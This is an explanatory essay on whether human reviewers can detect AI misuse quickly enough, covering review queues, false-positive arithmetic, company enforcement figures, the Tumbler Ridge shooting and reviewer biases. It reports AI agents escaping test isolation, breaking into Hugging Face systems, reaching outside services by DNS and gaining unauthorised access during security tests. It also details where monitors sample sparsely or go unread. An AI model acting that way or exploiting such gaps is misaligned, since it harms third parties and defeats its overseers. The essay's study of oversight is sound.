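# Can human detection of AI misuse keep pace with AI development?

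## What does it mean to rely on people to catch misuse of AI?

Misuse of AI is the use of an AI system to cause harm, for example by writing malware or running a fraud. Harm that a system causes against its user's wishes is usually discussed separately, as accident or loss of control. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, use safeguards to prevent, detect or stop misuse. Some safeguards are automated, while others depend on a person to review a user's activity and decide whether it is misuse. Detection is human-in-the-loop when decisive action has to wait for that person's decision.

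The phrase "human in the loop" is older than chatbots. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces it to aviation, where the human is there to prevent unintended harm, to autonomous weapons, where the human authorises consequential acts, and to machine learning, where people's corrections become training data. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires natural persons to oversee high-risk AI systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as monitoring a system and intervening in it, and judges oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. Most of this writing is about machines that make mistakes, not malicious users. The definition also fits misuse reasonably well, but the overseer must then watch the person giving the instructions, who may be trying hard to look harmless.

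### One request, from question to ban

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to get a knife past the scanners at a particular courthouse. The person may be planning an attack, writing a crime novel, or testing the scanners under contract.

The model responds first, and no person reads the answer as it appears. The model's training may lead it to refuse. A classifier, an automated system that scores text or activity for signs of a given kind of misuse, may also cut the answer off partway through, which is called blocking monitoring. People have shaped both the model and the classifier beforehand, by writing rules and choosing training examples. If the model does not refuse and no classifier stops the answer, the user has it within seconds, and banning the user later cannot take it back.

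Misuse may still be detected. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*, updated in May 2026, lists classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching (comparing a file's digital fingerprint with those of known files). These tools place a flag on activity that may be misuse. Checking activity after it is over is called after-the-fact monitoring, and it can only limit what happens next. People can also start the process. OpenAI responds to user reports, and Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists the company's enforcement team, intelligence partners and open sources alongside its automated tools.

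Then a person reads the case. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, which deals with violence, explains that an automated system may pick up a signal of concern without capturing intent or nuance. The reviewer looks at the context and finds a violation, passes the case up for closer human review, or dismisses it. The rest of the conversation might show why someone asked the courthouse question, if it includes forty pages of a novel or reveals a grudge against a named judge.

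False positives, which are flags on harmless activity, can far outnumber correct flags when the base rate, the share of all activity that is misuse, is low. If, hypothetically, one conversation in 10,000 is misuse, and a classifier catches all misuse but also flags one harmless conversation in 100, about 100 of every 101 flags are false. People or other software must then sort the flags. Human reviewers also depend on the classifier to find misuse. According to OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse*, the company's internal experts review this kind of misuse only when a classifier has flagged something, so they do not search the conversations it did not flag.

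If the reviewer finds a bannable offence, OpenAI aims to revoke the user's access immediately, and it may also ban their other accounts and try to stop them from opening new ones. The company refers some cases to the police, who must review them and decide what to do. A banned user can appeal, which leads to another review. Not every ban can involve this much human review. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives 1.45 million banned accounts for July to December 2025, or nearly 8,000 a day. At that scale, software probably closed many of them without a person reading the case. Some of the bans may not have been for misuse, since Anthropic also enforces rules about which regions may use its products.

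The last step is learning from the case. Anthropic's investigators work out what the user was doing and how, identify who was behind it where the evidence allows, and use the findings to change classifiers, policies and product safeguards. They share some findings with governments and other partners. This work is slow and takes skill, and it helps with later cases, not the one being investigated. A better classifier, for example, may stop the next person who asks about the courthouse.

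### Approving, interrupting and reviewing afterwards

A law or company policy that calls for "human oversight" can mean quite different things, depending on when the person comes in.

A person may have to approve each action before an AI takes it. AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little direction, often stop to ask permission in this way. In principle, human review can't fall behind, because the AI waits for approval. But Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users who face repeated prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve. A more basic problem for preventing misuse is that the person giving approval is normally the user, and a user who intends harm will say yes. An outsider would have to approve the actions instead, but a chatbot that waited for an outsider's consent to each reply would be of little use.

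Alternatively, a person can supervise the activity as it happens, with the power to interrupt it. Gaube and colleagues call this real-time oversight, in which the overseer halts, modifies or overrides a single output before harm occurs. For this to work, they write, the relevant information must reach the overseer in time, and the overseer must notice it and interpret it correctly. The overseer must also have the authority and skill to act, and an intervention must exist that would work in the circumstances. Long stretches of passive watching make failure more likely, because people are bad at staying vigilant when nothing happens.

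The person may instead review a record afterwards. Gaube and colleagues describe a slower layer of oversight that works this way, in which people study data gathered over days or weeks, then retrain or redesign the system to prevent future harm.

When someone reviews a conversation after the model has answered, whether they can still interrupt the misuse depends partly on how long it lasts. A fraud that needs the model's help every day for a month gives a reviewer many chances to stop it. Someone who reads Monday's conversation can close the account before Thursday's. If the user needed only one answer, a reviewer working at the same speed can only document what happened.

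### The argument that people are too slow

The case against relying on people comes down to four premises:

1. The policy acts decisively only once a person has recognised the misuse.
2. Recognition takes time, and reviewers are limited in number.
3. Some misuse finishes sooner than that, or comes in greater volume than the reviewers can handle.
4. New models change what reviewers must recognise faster than reviewers and rules adapt.

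It follows that such a policy fails for at least some harms.

A person can prevent harm from AI misuse only if the response takes less time than the misuse needs to do its harm. The response time runs from the harmful activity to effective action against it, and is the sum of the waits for a flag, for review and for intervention. When more flags arrive each day than reviewers can clear, the queue grows by the difference, and each new case waits longer than the one before. A review team that is quick enough in an ordinary week may therefore be too slow in the week of an attack. New models can also lengthen the response time, because a reviewer who meets an unfamiliar method needs longer to understand it, or never recognises it.

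The conclusion is modest, since a single kind of harm with H below R is enough to establish it. This makes it easy to defend but not very informative without an account of how many such harms there are and how severe they get. Defenders of present practice can most easily object to the first premise, because many safeguards work without a person having to act first. The argument does not apply when software blocks an answer and a person checks the decision later, though some innocent users will be blocked. Developers can also act before any misuse begins. With pre-release gating, they release a model only if it has passed certain tests or has specified safeguards in place. With a staged release, they give the model to a small vetted group first and widen access later.

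Much of the support for the claim that people are slow to recognize misuse comes from research on human oversight. Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents produce actions and intermediate outputs faster than users can meaningfully review them, and that long reliance on automation erodes the skills an overseer needs. Gaube and colleagues point to the shrinking time between developing a system and deploying it, and warn that badly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. Both groups still want people to oversee AI. Mitchell and colleagues call for interfaces with deliberate friction and for rotating shifts that help overseers stay attentive, while Gaube and colleagues offer a framework for designing effective oversight.

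*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, gives the fullest account of the timing problem. It divides the delay in human review into the same three waits and notes that review teams are small and cannot grow quickly in an emergency. A surge of flags could then lengthen the delay until review comes too late to help. The paper is about losing control of the AI agents that companies run internally, but its reasoning about delay also applies to misuse, because a queue is just as long whether a person or a machine started the activity. Intervening against misuse is harder, however, because a company can shut down a job on its own computers, but a banned user may keep the answers already obtained and take the next question to another company's model.

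Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, warned the United Nations Security Council on 23 September 2026 that AI might advance at a speed where "people can no longer follow what's happening or intervene when needed", as quoted by Pistillo and colleagues. EconoTimes' *Altman Says AI Training Requires an Extremely Strong Case for Human Control* reports a further warning from the same briefing, that AI systems could advance faster than institutions can adapt. These remarks come close to the third and fourth premises, but misuse was not his main worry. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*, the two chief dangers he named were losing control of the future to AI and the concentration of power in too few hands. He asked for common standards for testing models and keeping human oversight, and for "accurate and speedy" incident reporting, as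 quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). Asking for these measures suggests he thinks it is still possible to keep people able to intervene.

David Stiefel, who directs biological policy at the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, states the opposing view well in *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* (September 2026). He starts from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a set of case studies of operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas including cyber operations, fraud and biological misuse. In each case Anthropic stopped the activity and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards, and where appropriate it passed intelligence to authorities and other companies. Stiefel finds this encouraging. He argues that people do try to misuse AI, but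 that layers of software and investigators have kept the risks manageable, and he wants those layers to grow along with the technology.

The cases are evidence that detection involving people can work, but weaker evidence of how often it works, because a company can publish only the misuse it found. "Disrupted" also covers a wide range, from a user stopped at the first question to one stopped after weeks of help. Stiefel concludes that the risks stay under control if safeguards scale with the technology. A critic could accept every case in Anthropic's report and still hold that some other harms happen too quickly for people to stop. The dispute is over how large that group of harms is, and whether safeguards can grow as quickly as Stiefel asks.

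### Two senses of keeping pace

Within one incident, keeping pace means that someone steps in before the harm is done (R is smaller than H). These times range from seconds to weeks. Across model generations, it means that detection adapts before the next model makes it out of date. Developers have to retrain classifiers, brief reviewers and amend rules in the time between model releases, which can be short. ABC News noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had both released new models in the week or so after their chief executives first called for slowing the pace of frontier AI development.

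A company can succeed in one sense and fail in the other. One company's staff might read every flag within a minute, but use guidance written for a model that could only explain how to break into a computer network. If the company's new model can carry out the break-in, the staff will be looking for the wrong thing. Another company might rebuild its classifiers before every release but leave each flag unread for four days. Its classifiers would recognise the newest kinds of misuse, but staff would see the flags too late. More reviewers would help the second company, while the first needs time to study a model before the public gets it, which gating and staged release can provide.

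In either sense, the developer has to be able to see what users do. With an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run, the developer sees none of it. Reviewers receive no flags and there are no accounts to ban, so the developer has to make any checks before releasing the files.

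## How long does human review take, and how much can it cover?

Companies have published enough figures to roughly test the premise that recognising misuse takes time and that reviewers are few. Nearly all of these figures concern AI agents that the companies run internally for research and engineering, where the worry is that an agent will exceed its instructions. Comparable data on customer misuse are scarce. The internal figures are still useful because review and intervention should, if anything, be easier when a company monitors its own agents.

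### Where the time goes

Pistillo and colleagues want AI companies to report "time-to-review-and-patch", which is another name for the response time and its three waits. Software largely determines how soon a flag appears, and staffing determines how long it sits in a queue. The wait for intervention depends on how hard the case is to understand, who has the authority to act, and whether anyone has built a mechanism for intervening.

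The main example is an incident that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026. An agent on an internal run had used DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, to reach an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring software flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and the run ended 2.5 hours after that. This took at most 168 minutes in total, about nine-tenths of it after the review began. More reviewers could have saved three minutes at best. Some of the last 2.5 hours was presumably spent working out what the agent was doing.

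In another OpenAI incident, in July 2026, most of the delay came before a useful alert rather than in the human response to it. The company was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws, on agents that it believed it had cut off from the internet. In its technical report, OpenAI dates their escape to 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to find out whether OpenAI's own data had leaked. The alert that led OpenAI to its own agents came on 19 July, eleven days after the escape. Staff made the connection and began containment on 20 July.

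There had been earlier signs, including an alert on 27 June about a related run, but on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. That concerns the accuracy of human review rather than its speed. OpenAI now estimates that its current monitoring software, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. If so, even a 2.5-hour response would have been early enough. OpenAI made this estimate about its own software, with hindsight, but it suggests that the wait for a flag can be much shorter.

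The published case closest to ordinary misuse involves human contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic. In April 2026, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), they exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained a key to several models, including Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released generally. They could reach Mythos Preview for roughly two weeks. Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, but that figure leaves out nearly all of the time the model was exposed.

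Flagging an incident can also take months. A letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, is about incidents in which the company's models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The earliest, in April 2026, went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi takes this as a reason to doubt the company's assurance that its monitoring would catch a seriously misbehaving model.

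OpenAI has since set targets for its research systems. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the people paged cannot show within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Meeting both targets would mean pausing a severe case in about an hour. The rule on pausing may matter more than the time limits, since it makes stopping the default when a reviewer is unsure. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers the page, so that stopping them would not require a person.

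### How many cases people read

Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 internal transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them, or one in 2,000, according to figures that Pistillo and colleagues combine from two of the company's publications. The monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, which implies a total of 50 to 100 million a week, so people read at most about one transcript in a million. These figures cover only Anthropic's most-used internal platform. At OpenAI, software escalates between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 internal coding sessions for review.

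Anthropic's reviewers almost always read a transcript within a week of its creation, and within a few days when a model is newly deployed. That might be fast enough for a slow fraud, but an agent, or a person using one, can do a great deal of work in a week.

Software selects the 50 by filtering out probable false positives. It summarises what is left, and researchers who specialise in controlling AI systems read the remainder. Depending on how good the filter is, those 50 might include nearly everything that deserves a person's attention, or most of the serious cases could be among the 99,950 that nobody opens. Anthropic has acknowledged that it did not extensively evaluate the summarising and human-review steps, and Pistillo and colleagues know of no published test of human reviewers at this stage by any company. They propose planting fake violations in the traffic and counting how many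 get through, much as American airport security projects images of fake weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays.

Some activity never reaches the filter because the monitors check only a sample of it. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's August 2026 report showed that one monitor covered all the reasoning of common internal agents, while another checked only 25% of the consequential actions of common coding agents. For other internal traffic in which a model used tools, the rate was 0.2%, or one item in 500. Sampling at that rate is much more likely to include part of a long activity than a short one. If each item is selected independently, a single exchange goes unchecked 99.8% of the time, while a campaign of 500 exchanges has a 63% chance that at least one is checked (1 − 0.998⁵⁰⁰), though the monitor may still fail to recognise the misuse. By the end of August, Anthropic had extended its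 after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of agents built on its frontier models, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

Coverage can also fail without anyone realising. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers for biological misuse did not run on 133 million exchanges between its models and about 50,000 outside contractors hired to rate and converse with them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* explains that a setting meant for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging. Reviewers therefore received no flags from this traffic, and having more reviewers would not have helped. Anthropic later ran a classifier over the transcripts it had kept. Excluding the work of people paid to attack the safeguards, it flagged 62 transcripts. The company found no evidence of concerning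 misuse in them, so the episode probably did no harm.

### What companies publish about customers

The main public figures for customers are enforcement counts. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, or about 63,000 a day.

| | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Appeals that succeeded | 1,700 | 42,000 |
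| Successes as a share of appeals | 3.3% | 10.6% |

If a person had spent five minutes on each ban in the first half of 2026, Anthropic would have needed about 1,200 full-time reviewers for that work alone, assuming each read for 30 hours a week. This makes it even more likely that software closed most of the accounts.

Bans rose nearly eightfold, but Anthropic does not break the total down by reason, so the increase could reflect more misuse, more users, better detection, or a campaign against people in unsupported countries. The share of appeals that succeeded might have tripled because bans became less accurate, because Anthropic became more generous on appeal, or because more wrongly banned people appealed. The 10.6% success rate is not an error rate for bans in general, since only about one banned user in 29 appealed, and those who did are unlikely to be typical. The figures also don't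 show how long misuse went on before a ban, and they exclude misuse that Anthropic missed.

In the first half of 2026 Anthropic made 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the American clearing house for suspected child sexual exploitation. Hash matching produced 12,614 of these, about 84%, and a classifier for previously unknown images produced another 2,018. Only 193 concerned such things as grooming, trafficking or an imminent risk to a child. Hash matching recognizes files that someone has already identified, so these figures don't show that detection works as well for an unfamiliar fraud or a new way of asking about a pathogen. The total can't show a trend either, because for the previous half-year Anthropic counted pieces of content (5,005) instead of reports.

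European law already requires more of online platforms. Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules* describes the reporting template under the Digital Services Act, which covers median response times to official orders, the time taken to handle users' notices, the outcomes of appeals, the number of moderators and the accuracy of automated tools. The response times are measured from when somebody complains, so they would not include the delay between the harmful activity and the first notice. The law also applies to only part of what an AI company does. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only certain features of its Claude.ai service.

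### Rare misuse and the reviewers' workload

A hypothetical company helps show why people read such a small share of conversations. Suppose its customers hold 100 million conversations a week, and 1 in 100,000 is dangerous. Suppose also that it has a very good detector, which catches 99% of the dangerous conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones.

| | Conversations | Flagged | Not flagged |
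|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 1,000 | 990 | 10 |
| Harmless | 99,999,000 | 99,999 | 99,899,001 |
| Total | 100,000,000 | 100,989 | 99,899,011 |

Of the 100,989 flags, 990 (just under 1%) are real. At five minutes per flag, reading them all takes about 8,400 hours a week. A reviewer who spends 30 hours of the working week reading, and the rest on breaks, training and difficult cases, gets through 360 flags, so the company needs about 280 reviewers.

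The review workload depends mostly on the detector's false-positive rate and hardly at all on how much misuse there is. If dangerous conversations were ten times rarer, the company would still need nearly 280 reviewers, and they would find about one real case per thousand flags. If the false-positive rate fell from 0.1% to 0.01%, there would be about 11,000 flags, 9% of them real, and about 31 reviewers could read them. This calculation doesn't show whether such a detector can be built, but it does explain why companies add more software between the flag and the reviewer instead of hiring enough people to read every flag.

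In the same example, suppose software passed only 50 flags a week to people, as at Anthropic. Even if all 50 were real cases, another 940 real cases would go unread. Software might act on those by itself, and several flags may belong to one user, so reading one flag could settle several. But a policy that waited for a person to recognise each case would miss about 95% of the real cases the detector had flagged.

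### When a surge arrives

Reviewers can keep up more easily in an ordinary week than after an incident that causes a surge of flags. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that produces 5,000 flags at a company whose staff review 50 a week. With no other work, the staff would need 100 weeks, nearly two years, to clear them. The time to clear a backlog is its size divided by the spare weekly capacity, which is the number of flags the staff can review in a week minus the number of new ones that arrive. With 25 new flags a week, the backlog would last 200 weeks, and with 50 it would never clear.

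The example is a useful warning but too pessimistic as a forecast. Anthropic's staff now read fifty transcripts a week after filtering, and nobody has shown that they couldn't read more. Pistillo and colleagues grant that review could speed up in an emergency, though they doubt it would be enough. At five minutes a flag, 14 full-time reviewers could clear 5,000 in a week. If each transcript took an hour, which is plausible for a long session by an agent, the same work would require 167 reviewers. Reviewers can also start with the worst cases, so if the software ranks the flags properly, only the least urgent would wait 100 weeks.

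Reviewers don't always have to read everything before responding. In the Hugging Face incident, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, counted about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on their improvised message board. OpenAI did not have to read them all before it stopped the whole evaluation. Misuse by customers is seldom so easy to stop. A thousand people attempting similar frauds from separate accounts look much like the many thousands of customers doing honest work, and closing the service to all of them would be drastic.

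### Can a company buy enough reviewers?

The shortage of reviewers in the published figures partly reflects what companies have chosen to spend. The 280 people in the example would cost $42 million a year at $150,000 each, which a leading AI company could afford. Companies can also move staff quickly. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic temporarily shifted roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, paused most new product features, and set conditions that each team had to meet before returning to its usual work. Most teams had met them by early summer.

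Anthropic's experience also shows that extra staff are not always enough. By spring 2026 the company was producing training environments, the simulated tasks on which its models practise, faster than it could vet them. A person had to decide each flagged case, and problems were arising faster than staff could filter or fix them. In April the company froze all changes to the environments for about a month, rebuilt its review process, and required every repaired environment to pass again before use. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use. This remedy worked largely because Anthropic could stop the inflow while it caught up. A company cannot make fraudsters stop sending requests while its reviewers catch up. It could close a feature or slow new sign-ups, but honest customers would bear much of the disruption.

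Staffing also has to match the hours at which misuse happens. A team of 280 working only weekdays could clear the whole week's flags, but one raised at 6 p.m. on Friday would wait 63 hours, until 9 a.m. on Monday. Working in shifts solves this, as does paging someone for the most serious alerts. But extra reviewers only shorten the wait between flag and review. They cannot read the 10 dangerous conversations that the detector missed, or traffic that nobody logged, and some misuse isn't flagged until a pattern builds up. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic has seen attackers use stolen accounts against the accounts' owners, and that it caught several of these attacks only by comparing many requests over time. This is one reason the company is moving towards keeping data for 30 days on its most capable models, even for customers who had chosen to have none kept.

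Shortening the wait for intervention requires something different, namely clear authority to act and tools that stop the right activity. OpenAI uses automated monitoring for customers' agents on some models. It can halt a conversation without human review, and it will sometimes halt an innocent one. Full human review would also affect innocent users, by exposing their private conversations. In the example above, employees would open about 100,000 of these every week, and in 99 out of 100 the customer would have done nothing wrong.

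## Do reviewers make the right decision once they are alerted?

A fast review achieves little if the reviewer reaches the wrong conclusion. Before the mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, OpenAI's staff had read the shooter's messages and had about eight months to act on them.

### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged a ChatGPT account and sent it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, described these steps in a letter to Canada's AI minister. The user, Jesse Van Rootselaar, had spent several days describing scenarios involving gun violence, according to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026). About a dozen employees debated what to do. Some thought the messages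 pointed to real violence and urged OpenAI's leaders to alert the Canadian police, but the leaders decided against it. OpenAI banned the account but found no "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a referral.

On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five pupils and a teacher at Tumbler Ridge Secondary School, and wounded about 25 other people before killing herself.

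After the ban, she opened a second ChatGPT account. OpenAI had a system for spotting banned users who return, but the company found the account only after her name became public. This failure was separate from the decision not to tell the police, but it made that decision matter more. OpenAI had banned her without telling anyone, so when it lost track of her, nobody was monitoring a person who had worried its own staff.

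Who decided not to tell the police, and why, is still in dispute. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, describes thirty complaints filed in September by people present at the shooting. The complaints allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the police, but the team responsible for public relations overruled them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied that the head of that team took part or that public relations played any role. British Columbia has also sued, arguing that one phone call to the police could have prevented the attack. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, notes that no court has tested these allegations.

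OpenAI refused to give the province the conversations. In September, the magazine Mother Jones published what it said were the conversations, without disclosing its sources, according to The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026). An amended lawsuit filed on 8 December alleges that the shooter had played out the attack dozens of times with ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT helped her with 3D-printing a high-capacity magazine, according to CBS News' *How ChatGPT helped fuel the Tumbler Ridge shooter's violent fantasies*. Judging the reviewers fairly would require knowing how much of this was in the first account by June 2025, because they could not have considered messages she had not yet written or had sent from an account OpenAI did not know about.

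### Was the decision wrong at the time?

People tend to overestimate how predictable an event was once they know it happened. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would now refer the June 2025 account to the police. She wrote this sixteen days after the killings, when it would have been hard to say anything else. But she also gave a reason that doesn't depend on hindsight. OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible because a person planning violence may never mention the target, means and timing to a chatbot.

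The requirement of imminence seems to me the weaker part of the old threshold.

The attack was eight months away, so a reviewer who concluded in June 2025 that it was not imminent was arguably correct. In that case the fault lay in the rule, and more careful reviewers would have made the same decision. Imminence is a sensible test for a police dispatcher deciding whether to send a car tonight, but less so for a company that is about to close a user's account and may never see their messages again. OpenAI still describes its standard as "imminent and credible risk", so much depends on how flexibly its staff interpret "imminent".

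O'Leary dated the work on the new criteria to "several months" before her letter, so it probably began before the shooting. If OpenAI had reopened its borderline cases under the new criteria, it might have referred this one in time. When a company changes its threshold, it takes fairly little work to reread the cases that fell just short of the old one, starting with those its staff disagreed about.

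It is uncertain what a referral would have achieved. The Wall Street Journal reported that police had already visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over mental-health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it. A report from OpenAI might have made them look again, or they might have filed it without acting. Still, the messages OpenAI had and the history the police had might have looked more serious together. Sam Altman apologised in April 2026 for not alerting the police. David Eby, the province's premier, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*).

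### What a lower threshold would cost

OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal that it weighs the risk of violence against users' privacy and the distress that needless police involvement can cause. To illustrate the trade-off, suppose reviewers see 10,000 accounts a year containing alarming talk of violence, and 10 of the users will later attack someone.

| | Strict threshold | Looser threshold |
|---|---|---|
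| Accounts referred to the police | 100 | 1,000 |
| Future attackers referred | 4 | 8 |
| Other people referred | 96 | 992 |
| Future attackers not referred | 6 | 2 |

Under the looser threshold, one referral in 125 concerns a future attacker, but half of those attackers would also have been referred under the strict threshold. The 900 extra referrals include four more attackers, or one for every 224 people who would have harmed nobody.

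Whether that is worthwhile depends largely on what the police do with a report. A phone call or a records check does an innocent person little harm, but a visit by armed officers can be dangerous. Futurism gathered objections when OpenAI's practice of referring users to the police drew public attention. Some readers feared that armed police would make mental-health crises worse. The article also raised the possibility that hoaxers could pose as someone else and type threats to get that person raided, which would become easier as the threshold fell. People who expect their chatbot to report them may also stop confiding in it, or switch to one that nobody monitors.

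Companies have some options short of calling the police. In April 2026 OpenAI was planning to let adults name a trusted contact whom it could notify if they seemed to need support. That could help someone in distress who wants support, but a person planning an attack can decline to name anyone.

### Why careful reviewers make mistakes

A dozen people debated the Tumbler Ridge case, far more attention than most flags receive. Ordinary review is more exposed to a problem that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) summarises her point that automation leaves people with the tasks they are worst at, which are watching a system that usually works and stepping in when it fails in unfamiliar ways. In misuse review, software can close the obvious cases and leave people the ambiguous ones, so reviewers see fewer clear cases from which to learn what misuse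 looks like.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms and showed them suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The wrong suggestions misled very experienced radiologists much less than inexperienced ones, but still often. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%.

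The percentages won't apply to people reading chat transcripts, but the situation is similar when software shows a reviewer a summary or risk score before the conversation. Mitchell and colleagues note that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. A company could reduce this effect by hiding the score until the reviewer has recorded a judgement. Summaries are harder to hide because reviewers use them to avoid reading everything.

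Alert fatigue has the opposite effect. A reviewer whose last 99 flags were false can reasonably expect the next to be false too, and may read it less carefully. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) tested a closely related effect by asking volunteers to look for tools in simulated X-ray images of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the bags contained one, but 30% when only one bag in a hundred did, largely because they gave up searching sooner. If the same is true of reviewing transcripts, a better filter saves reviewers' time and also makes them more accurate, by raising the share of real cases in what they read.

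Reviewers can also end up approving items without proper scrutiny because there are too many to review. When they run short of time, they must either leave some items unread or read them all less thoroughly. Naito cites evidence on patent examiners, who get less time for each application after a promotion. Once promoted, they searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid. The loss of time is a plausible explanation, since promoted examiners are presumably more experienced.

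Naito also calculates that if the workload grows by 30% a year and review capacity is otherwise fixed, doubling that capacity postpones overload by only 2.6 years (ln 2 ÷ ln 1.3). Naito's alternative is to limit how much work enters the queue, which in simulations postponed overload by a median of three years compared with strengthening review alone. Most of the simulations lost that advantage if the limit's effect faded within about six years. Naito assumed the ranges for these simulations rather than estimating them from data, so the result is better evidence about the logic than about any real institution.

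Unlike a patent office, an AI company can choose how many flags reach a person. When there are too many to review, some may go unopened, as at Anthropic, where staff read 50 transcripts a week, but reviewers can still read the rest carefully. Pistillo and colleagues expect that reviewers overwhelmed by AI agents' output will either rubber-stamp it or hand the reviewing to other AI agents.

### What Article 14 assumes

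Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design each high-risk system so that its overseers can understand its limits, notice anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop it. "High-risk" covers listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, so the article does not generally apply to staff who review chatbot misuse. But like many misuse policies, it rests on the assumption that a person with the right information and the power to stop a system will usually make the right decision.

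Naito objects that such rules presuppose enough capacity to scrutinise any volume of material. Mitchell and colleagues criticise governance frameworks for listing what overseers must be able to do while giving little attention to whether they realistically can. For example, a law can require overseers to know about automation bias, but the radiologists' results suggest that even long professional experience only partly protects against it. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, warn that an organisation can formally keep human oversight after losing the ability to scrutinise its machines' recommendations.

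Kasneci and Kasneci argue that oversight can work if the overseers have time, evidence and authority. Gaube and colleagues add training and clear assignment of the role. This seems right, but it makes a legal mandate for oversight much less reassuring on its own. At Tumbler Ridge, the reviewers had time, but they didn't know what the police knew about the shooter, and those who wanted to make a referral lacked the authority. OpenAI has since brought in mental-health and behavioural experts to help assess difficult cases. It has also set up direct contacts with the Canadian police, which should speed up a referral once someone has decided to make one.

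Article 14 goes further for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, generally requiring at least two people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. The effect of a second reviewer depends on how the two judgements are combined. Suppose each reviewer independently catches 70% of real cases and wrongly confirms 10% of harmless ones. If both must agree, they catch 49% of real cases and wrongly confirm 1% of harmless ones. If either can escalate alone, they catch 91% of real cases and wrongly escalate 19% of harmless ones. A company might sensibly require agreement before calling the police, but let any one reviewer demand a closer look. If both reviewers start from the same misleading summary, however, their errors will not be independent and the second reviewer will add less.

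### Testing reviewers with known cases

A company cannot tell how good its reviewers are by counting the misuse they find. Suppose the reviewers receive 1,000 real cases one year and catch 900, or 90%. The next year they receive 2,000 and, under pressure, catch 900 again, or 45%. The published total is the same, but missed cases have risen from 100 to 1,100.

Seeded tests measure reviewers' misses directly by planting cases with known answers in the ordinary queue. Airport software, for example, shows screeners fake weapons and reveals afterwards that they were not real. This measures each screener's performance and makes apparent threats more frequent, which should help keep screeners alert.

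Such a test checks only the steps that the fake passes through. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover investigators had smuggled mock weapons or explosives past American airport security in 67 of 70 attempts. They were testing the whole checkpoint, including the searches of passengers. An AI company that had a tester make requests through an ordinary customer account, rather than planting a fake in the reviewers' final queue, would also catch failures of the classifier and of the software that filters its flags.

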